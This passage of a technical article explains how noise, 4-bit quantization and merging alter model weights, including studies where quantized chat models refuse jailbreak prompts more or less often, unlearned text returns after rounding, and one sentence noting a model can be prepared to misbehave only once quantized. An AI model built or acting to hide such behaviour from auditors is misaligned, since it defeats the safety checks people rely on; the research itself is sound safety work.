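D is 0 if the same copies rank highest on every task, and 1 if a copy's rank on one task doesn't help predict its rank on another. With seven tasks, its maximum is about 1.17, reached when the rankings oppose each other as much as possible. D rose steadily with model size.

A value of D near 1 shows that gains on different tasks are unrelated, but not that a gain on one task makes the model worse at another. Noisy test scores also push D toward 1. If the true correlation between two tasks is 0.6, but half of the variation in each set of scores is due to chance, the measured correlation is only 0.3. Uneven damage could also explain why D rises with model size. Noise damages some copies of a small model more than others, and a badly damaged copy does worse at every task, which makes the rankings agree. Larger models suffer less of this shared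 damage.

Varied pretraining may be the reason that small random weight changes can improve a model at a particular task. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves, then made 1,000 noisy copies and looked for ones that continued a straight line well. They found none among the copies of an untrained network. A network trained only on straight lines was already nearly perfect, so noise could hardly improve it. A network trained on a mixture of lines, waves and other shapes often continued the line wrongly, but some of its noisy copies continued it correctly.

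### Selecting copies and letting them vote

Gan and Isola turned this into a training method called RandOpt, which uses no gradients:

1. Make 5,000 noisy copies of the model.
2. Score each on 200 training examples and keep the best 50.
3. Give each new question to all 50 and return the most common answer.

They compared it with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning methods that adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026), in *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, give averages over 25 combinations of model and task, with equal training computation for the three methods:

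| Method | Answers per question | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 41.9 |
| Best single noisy copy | 1 | 43.5 |
| PPO | 1 | 47.7 |
| GRPO | 1 | 48.8 |
| Vote of the 50 best copies | 50 | 56.3 |

The best single copy gains only 1.6 points, so most of the improvement appears only with voting. The comparison also favors RandOpt, which uses 50 answers per question while the other methods use one. When Gan and Isola allowed the other methods 50 answers too, the gap shrank. On Countdown with the 7-billion-weight OLMo 3, the other methods then reached about 79%, and RandOpt reached 85%.

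Voting can help even if no copy is better than the original. Suppose each copy answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives any particular wrong answer at most 10% of the time. Out of 50 votes, the right answer gets about 20 and each wrong one about 5 or fewer, so the vote is almost always right.

Some of the gain is also just formatting. On GSM8K, the checker rejected a correct number if the model didn't put it after a required marker. With the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5, the vote fixed the format on 19.0% of the questions and corrected a wrong answer on 12.3%. (GRPO's gains included a large share of format fixes too.)

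Training a single model on the 50 copies' answers keeps much of the benefit without the voting. For the same Qwen model, this raised the GSM8K score from 79.8% to 84.3%, while voting among the copies scored 87.1%. MIT's *Iterative RandOpt* repeats the search around the resulting model.

### Random biases on a frozen model

If the improvement comes mostly from voting, then other ways of producing varied answers should work about as well. Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* without changing any weights. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, before choosing the next one. For each "copy", they drew one random number per token and added the same numbers to the logits at every step of every question. One copy might slightly favor "so" and another "therefore". They then selected the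 best 50 of 5,000 copies and let them vote, as in RandOpt.

The two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. The output biases did significantly better on three and significantly worse on three. These are some of the results, along with a simpler baseline that takes 50 random answers from the original model and votes, with no selection:

| Model and task | Original | Weight noise | Output biases | Plain voting |
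|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| OLMo-3-7B, competition math | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B, chemistry | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, GSM8K | 81.0% | 87.9% | 87.6% | 88.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 12.5% | 33.2% | 40.4% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, chemistry | 6.3% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 2.5% |

Plain voting is enough for the stronger models on several tasks. With OLMo-3-7B on Countdown, Gan and Isola reported 66.8% for plain voting, while Dufour and colleagues got 92.0%. The weaker baseline made the case for specialists look better than it was. Selection matters more for weak models, but the 31.9% in the last row is exactly the score for giving the most common answer to every chemistry question.

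Weight noise may also act mainly by shifting the logits. For small changes, the shift is roughly proportional to the noise. On Countdown with OLMo-3-7B, this linear approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the changes in the most probable token at σ = 0.001, but only 47.2% at σ = 0.004. This makes it plausible that weight noise and a fixed output bias would give similar results, but it doesn't show that they work in the same way, because the shifts from weight noise vary with the text.

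Dufour and colleagues' results undermine the inference that a large gain from voting means the copies have different expertise, but they don't rule out useful structure near the original weights. They tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, while the highest solution densities came from larger models. An output bias is also equivalent to a small change in the network's last layer, so a good bias arguably counts as a useful variant itself.

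### Luck in selection

When many noisy copies are tested and the best one is chosen, its score exaggerates how good it is. Suppose the original answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and 1,000 copies are all exactly as good. Each copy flips 10 of the 100 answers, and each flip is equally likely to go from wrong to right or from right to wrong. The chance that all 10 go from wrong to right is 1 in 1,024, so about one copy should score 70. About ten more should gain nine answers and lose one, scoring 68. On new questions, all the copies would still average 60 out of 100.

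When the best of many noisy copies is selected by its score, that score tends to overstate its improvement. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and the effect is large in practice. For OLMo-3-7B on Countdown, Dufour and colleagues found that the best noisy copy gained 11 points on the questions used to select it but 2.4 on new ones. In another test on new questions, selected copies averaged 69.7%, compared with 69.4% for randomly chosen noisy copies.

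Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, show that a small test can weed out bad copies of a model but can't pick the best of the good ones. They ranked 200 altered copies of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5, produced by a guided search, by their scores on 200 GSM8K questions. Over the lower three quarters of the ranking, copies with higher scores also did better on separate test questions. Near the top, scores on the selection questions rose from about 80% to 88%, while accuracy on the test questions stayed near 68%. Using 1,000 selection questions instead of 200 raised the test accuracy of the final choice by about 2.5 points.

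In some cases the changed copy that scores best on the selection questions is no better than the original on the test questions. On competition math, the best of 1,000 randomly changed copies of the same Qwen model scored 63.3% on the selection questions, against 58.0% for the original. On the test questions it scored 39.8%, against 41.0% for the original.

### Copies that still help on new questions

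In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tried to exclude noisy copies that scored well by luck. For each of 18 models, they made 300 noisy copies at each of several noise sizes and scored them on 32 GSM8K questions. They then tested the best 20 on 64 new questions and called a copy an expert if it still beat the original by at least 10 points and wrote fluently.

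On average, 20% of the selected copies passed. Twelve of the 18 models had at least one expert, but in four of those, 3% or less of the selected copies passed, which is low enough to be luck. An equally good copy that flips 13 of the 64 answers at random has about a 5% chance of meeting the 10-point threshold.

Luck can't explain the highest shares, which were 87% for both Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B. Six of the eight models with clearly more than 3% were versions of Qwen, the family in which Gan and Isola measured how density grows with size. Qwen3.6-27B reached only 12%, so the share of experts doesn't simply rise with size across models. (A model that already solves nearly every problem has little room for a 10-point gain.)

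At least some of the experts also resembled the result of ordinary training. Gröger and colleagues used the same task to train a "shift adapter", which adds one constant vector to the intermediate values at each layer. The adapter solved 1.36 times as many of an expert's newly solved problems as chance would predict.

### Tolerance and useful variants

The best evidence that useful changes lie near the original weights comes from a method that builds a single model instead of having many models vote. Zhang and colleagues combined the changes from 500 noisy copies into one, giving more weight to those that scored well and pointed in compatible directions. They kept the result only if it helped on examples they hadn't used to build it, then searched again from the new weights. The final models gave one answer per question and averaged 50.0 across the 25 combinations of model and task, 8.1 points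 above the originals.

Simple averaging doesn't achieve this, because the average of 50 nearly perpendicular changes is only about a seventh as long as each of them. Dufour and colleagues found that an averaged OLMo-3-7B scored 68.4% on Countdown, barely above the original's 66.6%. Zhang and colleagues' method uses repeated selection to choose the direction of the combined change and sets its length separately. Its success shows that a search can find better weights, but not that a single random step often will.

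A region of weight space can tolerate noise and still contain variants that are better at some task, because tolerance and improvement can refer to different behaviors. Gan and Isola point out that the average loss can be flat while the score on each task rises in some directions and falls in others. A change that leaves the average loss the same may then make the model slightly better at arithmetic and slightly worse at chemistry. Without selection, these gains and losses would tend to cancel across many copies.

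Tolerance may even make some useful behaviors easier to find. Gröger and colleagues repeated their search for nine other behaviors, such as answering in bullet points or copying the input. For each behavior they trained a shift adapter, then measured how far they could rescale and rotate its vectors before it lost half its effect. Random search found experts for 17% of the model-behavior pairs in the most tolerant quarter and for none in the least tolerant quarter. A wider range of working vectors is easier to hit by chance, but the trained adapters also tended to produce the more tolerant behaviors most strongly, so those behaviors may just be easier in general.

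Across those nine behaviors, only 1.3% of the selected copies were experts, compared with 20% on GSM8K. The three behaviors with the narrowest regions were answering in French, talking like a pirate and acting as a grumpy critic, and none of the 18 models had an expert for any of them. Noise that often improves a model's score on word problems seems very unlikely to give it a new persona, even in a search of hundreds of copies.

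## Rounding the weights: quantization

Unlike adding random noise, rounding the weights is common for models that people intend to use. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits by replacing it with the nearest of a small set of values. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, points out that chat models on laptops and phones are usually 4-bit copies, which a third party often makes with a single command. People usually check that the copy is still capable but assume that it refuses the same requests as the original.

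### How rounding works

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, has four steps:

1. Split each weight matrix into small groups, often of 64 weights.
2. In each group, space the permitted levels evenly from the smallest weight to the largest. Four bits allow 16 levels, so the gap between neighboring levels, called the step, is the group's range divided by 15.
3. Store each weight as the number of its nearest level, from 0 to 15, along with the group's step and lowest level.
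4. When the model runs, restore each weight as the lowest level plus its number times the step.

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.15 to 0.15. The step is 0.30/15 = 0.02, and four of the weights might come out like this:

| Original weight | Stored number | Restored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.062 | 11 | 0.07 | +0.008 |
| −0.017 | 7 | −0.01 | +0.007 |
| 0.118 | 13 | 0.11 | −0.008 |
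| −0.094 | 3 | −0.09 | +0.004 |

Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step. With a step of 0.02, the errors fall between −0.01 and 0.01, and if they are spread evenly, their typical (root-mean-square) size is 0.02/√12, or about 0.0058. If the weights have a standard deviation of 0.05, the typical error is about 12% of that.

Kaya measured about 9.4% in two real models with 3 billion weights. That is close to the roughly 9% expected if the weights follow a bell curve, because 64 numbers drawn from one typically span about 4.7 standard deviations, not 6 as in the example. The step and the lowest level take 16 bits each, which adds half a bit per weight in groups of 64, so a "4-bit" file of this kind uses 4.5 bits per weight.

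Small groups limit the error caused by unusually large weights. If one weight in the example were 0.60, the step would grow to 0.05 and the typical error to 0.014, or 29% of the other weights' spread. The larger error would affect only the 64 weights in that group.

The error grows quickly as the number of bits falls. For the same range and spread:

| Bits | Levels | Step | Typical error | Relative size |
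|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.0012 | 0.0003 | 0.7% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.02 | 0.0058 | 12% |
| 3 | 8 | 0.043 | 0.012 | 25% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.029 | 58% |

*From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers widely regard 4 bits as the best trade-off, and that rounding weights to 2 bits usually makes a model collapse. The damage at a given number of bits also depends on how the model was trained, particularly on its learning-rate schedule.

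### Choosing errors that matter less

A weight's rounding error is multiplied by the weight's input, so an error of 0.008 changes the layer's output by 0.008 if the input is 1 and by 0.08 if the input is 10. Two popular methods, AWQ and GPTQ, run sample text through the model to measure these inputs, then use the measurements to reduce the error that rounding causes in the layer's output.

AWQ protects the weights that multiply large inputs. It might double such a weight before rounding and halve the input, which leaves their product unchanged. As long as the doubled weight doesn't widen the group's range, the rounding error stays the same size but is multiplied by an input half as large.

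GPTQ rounds the weights in order and adjusts the remaining ones to make up for each error. Suppose the allowed values are 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.07, and two weights, 0.062 and 0.025, multiply inputs that are nearly always equal. Rounding them separately gives 0.07 and 0.03, so their sum is 0.013 too high. GPTQ rounds the first to 0.07, lowers the second by 0.008 to 0.017, and then rounds that to 0.01. The sum is then 0.007 too low, although the second weight ends up farther from its original value.

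In Kaya's 4-bit copies of Llama-3.2-3B, GPTQ moved the weights farther than plain rounding (11.1% against 9.3%), but this didn't keep the loss lower. Measured on the original model's own harmless replies, the loss rose by 0.043 with GPTQ, 0.038 with plain rounding and 0.032 with AWQ. In Qwen2.5-3B, it rose by 0.144 with plain rounding and 0.080 with AWQ, while GPTQ failed, raising it by 9.3.

The methods tend to do badly on the same texts. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 pairs of 3- and 4-bit methods on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The errors of two methods on the same web texts had an average correlation of 0.82. Which texts have the largest errors therefore seems to depend more on the model and the text than on the method.

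### Flips and decision margins

Rounding changes many answers while barely changing accuracy. Blagojevich and Sunderland gave 31,275 public questions to their two decision models, with 9 and 27 billion weights, and sorted every changed answer:

| Model and format | Answers changed | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | One wrong answer to another | Net change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
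| 9B, 8-bit | 183 | 83 | 82 | 18 | −1 |
| 9B, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 1,108 | 527 | 413 | 168 | −114 |
| 27B, 8-bit | 264 | 126 | 104 | 34 | −22 |
| 27B, 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 1,000 | 436 | 430 | 134 | −6 |
| 27B, 4-bit (NVFP4) | 1,502 | 762 | 560 | 180 | −202 |

Q4_K_M is a common format for running models at home with the program llama.cpp. NVFP4 is a floating-point format for Nvidia chips, and this version also rounded the intermediate results. The counts include the effect of switching software, which by itself changed about 155 of the larger model's answers. That number is more than half of its 8-bit total but a small part of its 4-bit totals.

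The 4-bit Q4_K_M copy of the larger model lost six right answers out of more than 31,000, so an accuracy check would pass it. Yet it got 436 questions wrong that the original got right. (It was also 1.5 points more accurate than the unrounded 9-billion-weight model, which takes up about as much memory, so someone choosing between the two should probably accept the flips.)

Most flips occur on questions where the original model had low confidence. In the smaller model, the top option had a probability below 0.7 on 16% of questions, and these accounted for 90% of the flips in the Q4_K_M copy and all of those in the 8-bit copy. Rounding to NVFP4 also flipped 11 of the 18,125 answers that the original gave with at least 90% confidence. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) found the same tendency on tests of social bias, where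 uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times more likely to change than confident ones.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, turn this into a formula for reward models, which score answers in order to train other models or pick the best of several candidates. Let m be the margin, the difference between a reward model's scores for two answers, and suppose rounding adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to that difference. The preference flips when the noise outweighs the margin, so

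Pr(flip) = Φ(−|m|/σ).

The chance of a flip is 31% for a margin of half σ, 16% for σ, 2.3% for 2σ and 0.1% for 3σ.

Across 30 combinations of reward model and 4-bit method, 89 to 100% of flips had margins below 2σ. The formula overestimated the total number of flips every time, typically by 20 to 45%. It did worse for ordinary chat models acting as judges, some of which flipped at margins of 3σ to 5σ. For one judge, it predicted a flip rate of 23.6%, but the actual rate was 37.6%.

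The formula also helps explain why small models are more fragile. In one family of reward models, the share of comparisons with a margin below 2σ fell from 25% at 0.6 billion weights to 7% at 8 billion. Using the same 4-bit format, the share of preferences that flipped fell from 6.8% to 1.2%.

In a reward model with a billion weights, Shewale and colleagues found that 60 preferences went from right to wrong and 59 went from wrong to right, so 4.0% of decisions changed but accuracy moved by only 0.03 points. The flips didn't cancel in the smallest model when a cruder 4-bit method was used. It made 258 correct preferences wrong and corrected 110, which lowered accuracy by 5 points.

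How much a flipped decision matters depends on how people use it. When reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to a math problem, rounding changed the chosen solution on 15 to 66% of problems, depending on the model and method. The final answer changed on only 3 to 10% of problems, because many solutions reached the same answer.

Researchers disagree somewhat about what rounding does to the margins. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed in 2026 that it shrinks them, so that the new margin is m′ ≈ c·m + b, with c usually below one. Blagojevich and Sunderland report that this rule predicted flip rates across 16 models with a median error of one percentage point. Shrinking a positive margin leaves it positive, so an answer changes only if the offset b or leftover noise pushes its margin below zero. With c = 0.9 and b = −0.3, for example, every answer with a margin below 0.33 would flip.

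*Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tested the rule on a small decision model and found that rounding the weights barely shrank the margins, with c between 0.95 and 1.01. The offset went from −0.02 at 8 bits to −1.23 at 3 bits, and the noise also grew. Shewale and colleagues did see margins shrink, but including the shrinkage didn't improve their predictions on new comparisons. In practice, the original margin is the useful number whether or not rounding shrinks margins.

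Average measures of divergence are less reliable for comparing results across studies. Felicio tested how well KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of predicted probabilities, ranks altered copies of models by how many decisions they change. It ranked 0.2% of pairs in the wrong order when the copies came from one model and were tested on one text, and 10.8% when the pairs came from different models and texts.

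### Kaya's matched test of refusals

If rounding acts like random noise, any change of the same size should affect refusals about as much. Kaya tested this in November 2026 on three chat models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B) and wrote down the main tests before collecting the data for them. The main 4-bit copies used plain rounding in groups of 64 weights.

The tests started replies in two ways. In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and continued a compliant reply from its first eight tokens, which Kaya took from a copy of the same model with its refusals removed. In the free start, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply itself. Another language model judged whether each reply did what the prompt asked.

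An 8-bit copy of each model served as a control. Its loss was almost the same as the original's, but in the forced start only 7 to 35% of its replies matched the original's token for token. The judge's labels changed for 3 to 10% of replies. These label changes nearly canceled out, and the net shift was at most 1.2 points, so a few changed replies are not evidence that rounding has weakened a model's refusals.

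The 4-bit copies showed two clear shifts, in opposite directions. The table gives the change in harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points:

| Situation | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | 0.0 | **+6.2** | −1.6 |
| Free start | **−10.3** | −2.3 | +3.8 |

Only the two figures in bold were statistically significant in the main tests. Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful continuations rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, and Llama-3.2-3B's rate of complying with jailbreak prompts fell from 45.0% to 34.8%.

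The 4-bit copy of Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of jailbreaks, by 5.7 points, so its shift doesn't mean that it became better at recognizing harm. A general decline in ability doesn't explain the shifts either, since Llama's loss rose the least of the three models at 4 bits and its refusals changed the most.

Kaya then took the rounding error E, the rounded weights minus the original weights, and built copies of the model with altered versions of it. The mirror copy subtracts E from the original weights instead of adding it. Three shuffled copies rearrange the errors within each group of 64 weights, and three Gaussian copies replace them with random noise that has the same norm as E in every row of each matrix. One more copy adds half of E, and another adds twice E.

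| Change added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror, −E | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half, ½E | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real error, E | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Double, 2E | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Three shuffled errors | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three Gaussian errors | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Average of the six random errors | +0.4 | −1.1 |

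(The row for E comes from a 16-bit model with the rounding error added, so it differs slightly from the actual 4-bit copies.)

The refusal rate shifts nearly in proportion to the dose of E, by +4.6 points per unit for Qwen and −7.2 for Llama. This would result if each weight's error slightly raised or lowered the rate and these effects added up. Reversing every error would then reverse the total shift, and random errors would shift the rate in either direction, averaging close to zero.

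A shift in refusals that is proportional to the rounding error is hard to catch by checking the loss. Near a minimum, the loss rises with the square of the error, so halving the error removes about three quarters of the rise in loss but only half of the shift in refusals. Applying half of Llama's rounding error raised the loss by only 0.005, compared with 0.038 for the full error, but it still lowered compliance by 5.8 points.

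Rounding damaged text prediction somewhat less than random errors of equal length in both models. In Qwen, rounding raised the loss by 0.144, while the random errors raised it by 0.164 on average. In Llama, rounding raised the loss by 0.038, compared with an average of 0.066 for the random errors.

Kaya concludes that the shifts are specific to the rounding error. The controls do show that the size of the change can't account for the shifts, but the rounding error could still affect refusals much as any other random draw would. Individual random copies of Llama shifted by as much as 7 points. The standard deviation across those six copies is about 5 points, so the 4-bit copy lies less than two standard deviations from their average. Kaya also ran the full set of controls only on the two combinations where a shift had already appeared, which makes a large shift from the real rounding error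 less surprising.

Results from other formats support this. AWQ reproduced Qwen's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0). Q4_K_M changed neither model significantly. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, raised the loss most in all three models, yet it left Qwen's forced-start behavior unchanged and cut Llama's compliance by 16 points. If successive errors have unrelated effects like these, repeatedly converting a model between formats won't necessarily push refusals in one direction.

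Kaya also measured how far the models' internal values moved along the direction that controls refusal. The real error moved both models the expected way, and the mirror moved them the opposite way. But some copies whose behavior hadn't changed moved about as far, so this measurement can't replace testing the replies.

The study is small, covering three models with at most 4 billion weights and one reply per prompt, cut off at 128 tokens. Six random errors give only a rough idea of their effect, and Llama's shuffled copies alone averaged −4.8 points, nearly half of the real shift. Neither mirror result was statistically significant by itself. The size of Qwen's shift is also uncertain. The judge missed many replies that were cut off just as they began to comply, and Kaya's hand labels for 400 pairs of replies put the shift at +19.4 points, with an interval from 6 to 33.

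### Why audits disagree

Other audits of quantized models have reported anything from a collapse of refusals to no loss at all. Part of the reason is that they tested different copies. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, wrote up results for two models on 1,067 difficult safety questions. The share of safe replies at 4 bits was:

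| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (16-bit original) | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| QUIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |

QUIK, which leaves some important weights unrounded, was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral, according to a language model that graded the replies. Five human experts also found that QUIK did not make Llama less safe, rating 90.8% of the quantized model's replies safe, compared with 90.6% of the original's. Testing only one of the two models would have led to the wrong choice of method for the other.

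The most alarming results are in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026), which covers 51 combinations of model and format. In 7 of 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 points while text quality stayed within 2 points of the original's or improved. The largest drop was 68 points, in a GPTQ copy of Llama-3.2-1B. No Q4_K_M copy's refusal rate changed by more than 3 points according to the judge, which fits Kaya's result for that format.

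The two studies conflict on AWQ and GPTQ. Kadadekar found that both methods lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate by more than 20 points. In Kaya's free start, the AWQ copy of the same model hardly changed, and the GPTQ copy became 5 points less compliant. The studies used different software to make the copies, and different prompts. Something besides rounding may also have changed in Kadadekar's worst cases, since the quality score of those Llama-3.2-1B copies rose by more than 8 points, and rounding rarely improves a model that much. A difference in prompt formatting could explain both the drop in refusals and the rise in quality, though this is only a guess.

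Some audits of quantized models change other things besides rounding the weights. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3% of harmful requests before quantization and 42.4% after 4-bit AWQ. But the study tested the AWQ copy with sampling settings chosen to make a model misbehave, and the original complied with 29.8% under similar settings, so rounding added about 13 percentage points. The other three methods in the study also train the model further. When that training used ten harmful examples, the 4-bit versions complied with 71 to 85% of requests, a result that reflects the fine-tuning more than the rounding.

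The choice of prompts also limits which shifts an audit can find. Most chat models already refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests, so audits that use them will tend to show lost safety rather than gains. Llama complied with 45% of Kaya's jailbreak prompts before quantization, so its compliance could rise or fall substantially.

Small audits also miss real shifts and turn up accidental ones. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a standard formula for the smallest net shift that a paired test can reliably detect:

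smallest shift ≈ 2.8 × √(share of items that flip / number of items).

The factor 2.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. If 15% of labels flip, a test with 100 prompts can reliably detect only shifts of about 11 points or more, and one with 1,000 prompts can detect shifts of about 3.4 points or more. A test with 100 prompts could easily miss a shift as large as Llama's.

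There is good evidence that some 4-bit copies refuse noticeably less than their originals and that others refuse more, but little evidence that 4-bit rounding has a general effect on refusals. Neither the number of bits nor the loss reliably predicts what a given copy will do. At 8 bits, Kaya found no significant shift in any copy after correcting for the number of tests.

### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

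Rounding can also undo much of the effect of unlearning, which is further training meant to remove specific knowledge, such as the text of a copyrighted book, without retraining from scratch. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that unlearned models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, and that 4-bit rounding raised this to 83%.

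One of their tests used the Harry Potter novels. The scores below measure how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the real text, with 100 for a perfect match:

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the novels | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After unlearning by gradient ascent | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| After unlearning by negative preference optimization | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |
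| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

Gradient ascent raises the loss on the text to be forgotten, and negative preference optimization treats that text as an example of a bad answer. Both versions also train the model to keep its predictions on other text the same. Rounding to 4 bits brought back most of the novels, while rounding to 8 bits brought back nothing. The retrained model's score stayed low, so rounding restores only knowledge that unlearning had left recoverable. On a set of news articles, AWQ and GPTQ restored about as much as plain rounding.

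Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the weight changes. Unlearning uses very low learning rates to avoid damaging the rest of the model, so each weight moves much less than a rounding step. If each weight moves by 0.0005 and the step is 0.02, only 0.0005/0.02, or 2.5%, of weights cross a boundary between two levels and round to a different value. The other 97.5% round to the same values they would have without unlearning. At 8 bits the step is about 0.0012, so more than 40% of weights cross a boundary. *QUAIL* (2026) and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) give much the same explanation.

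But the few weights that cross a boundary move by a full step. In the example, 2.5% of weights move by 0.02, so the average change is still 0.0005. *DAQ* (2026) describes a weight that fine-tuning raised from 5.0 to 5.3 and rounding returned to 5. On the same grid, rounding would turn a change from 5.3 to 5.6 into a change from 5 to 6. Over many weights, these losses and exaggerations balance, so rounding keeps the trained change along its original direction. It also adds scatter, which in the example is about six times as long as the trained change.

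*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) examined models that had picked up a preference from a light fine-tune. After 4-bit rounding by two methods, 99.8% and 99.4% of the trained change survived along its original direction, yet one method strengthened the preference and the other weakened it. Rounding can therefore weaken or strengthen the effect of a small trained change even when, on average, almost all of that change remains in the weights.

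More likely, knowledge returns because unlearning leaves the model in a fragile state. The rounding error in the example, 0.0058 per weight, is more than ten times the change made by unlearning. If almost any disturbance of that size makes the model produce the forgotten text again, rounding will too. Consistent with this, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports that unlearning survives 4-bit rounding better when it leads to a broad, flat region in which the model stays unable to produce the text. Adding random noise of matched size to an unlearned model, as Kaya did for refusals, would test this explanation directly.

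Larger, more concentrated weight changes survive rounding better. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but trained only the parts of the model most relevant to the forgotten text. With one version of negative preference optimization, this cut the model's score on that text after 4-bit rounding from 66.0 to 0, but its score on related material it was supposed to keep fell from 53.2 to 43.2. Newer methods reduce the problem without removing it. In *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026), all seven unlearning methods tested on a small Llama model left 3 to 24% more memorized text at 4 bits than at 8.

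People can also exploit rounding on purpose, by preparing a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone quantizes it.

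## Merging and averaging models

Merging combines the weights of two or more models, whereas noise and rounding alter the weights of one. The closest process in biology is genetic recombination, which gives offspring a mixture of their parents' DNA. Recombination works within a species because the parents' genes sit in matching positions. Merging similarly requires the models' weights to match by position, although it usually averages corresponding weights instead of taking one model's value.

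### The line between two models

The simplest merge is linear interpolation, which picks a point on the straight line between two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂.

The mixing weight t is the second model's share, so t = ½ gives the plain average. Two models can both work well while the points between them do badly. The loss barrier measures this:

barrier = (highest loss on the line) − ½(L(θ₁) + L(θ₂)).

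If both models have a loss of 0.5 and the loss peaks at 2.0 between them, the barrier is 1.5. Researchers call two models linearly mode connected if the barrier is about zero.

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, studied how much training two image classifiers must share before their average works. They trained a network for a while, made two identical copies, and finished training each copy on the same images in a different random order. When they split the copies at the start of training, averaging the copies' weights produced a network no better than random guessing, except for a tiny digit classifier. Averaging no longer reduced accuracy if the copies shared the first 3% of training for ResNet-20, a small photo classifier, or the first 20% for the larger ResNet-50. For two of the smaller networks, Frankle and colleagues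 also gave the late-splitting copies a full-length training run after the split. Averaging reduced accuracy no more than before, so the copies weren't compatible merely because they had less time to diverge.

### Matching the hidden units

One reason that separately trained networks don't average well is that the order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary. Take a network with one input x and two hidden ReLU units:

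f(x) = a₁ · max(0, w₁x) + a₂ · max(0, w₂x).

Network B below is network A with its two units swapped:

| | w₁ | w₂ | a₁ | a₂ | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1 | −1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| Network B | −1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B compute the same function because they have the same hidden units in a different order, and the order doesn't affect the sum of the units' contributions. But averaging the two networks' weights combines A's unit for positive inputs with B's unit for negative inputs, and vice versa. Their incoming weights cancel, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

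Rescaling causes a similar problem. The two-weight network discussed earlier computes the same function at (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), but at the average of those points, (5.5, 0.55), its output is about three times as large.

A network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ orderings of its hidden units that compute the same function, so two training runs will almost never end up with the same one. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) reorders one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible before averaging the two networks. Finding the best ordering is intractable in general, but the paper's fastest method finds a good one within seconds, using only the weights.

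After matching, the barrier disappeared between separately trained digit classifiers and between widened versions of a photo classifier, but it remained between standard-width versions. For networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger photo collection, matching cut the barrier by 67%. These results partly support a 2021 conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that nearly all the solutions found by ordinary training lie in one basin after reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect, though ordinary training may never find them.

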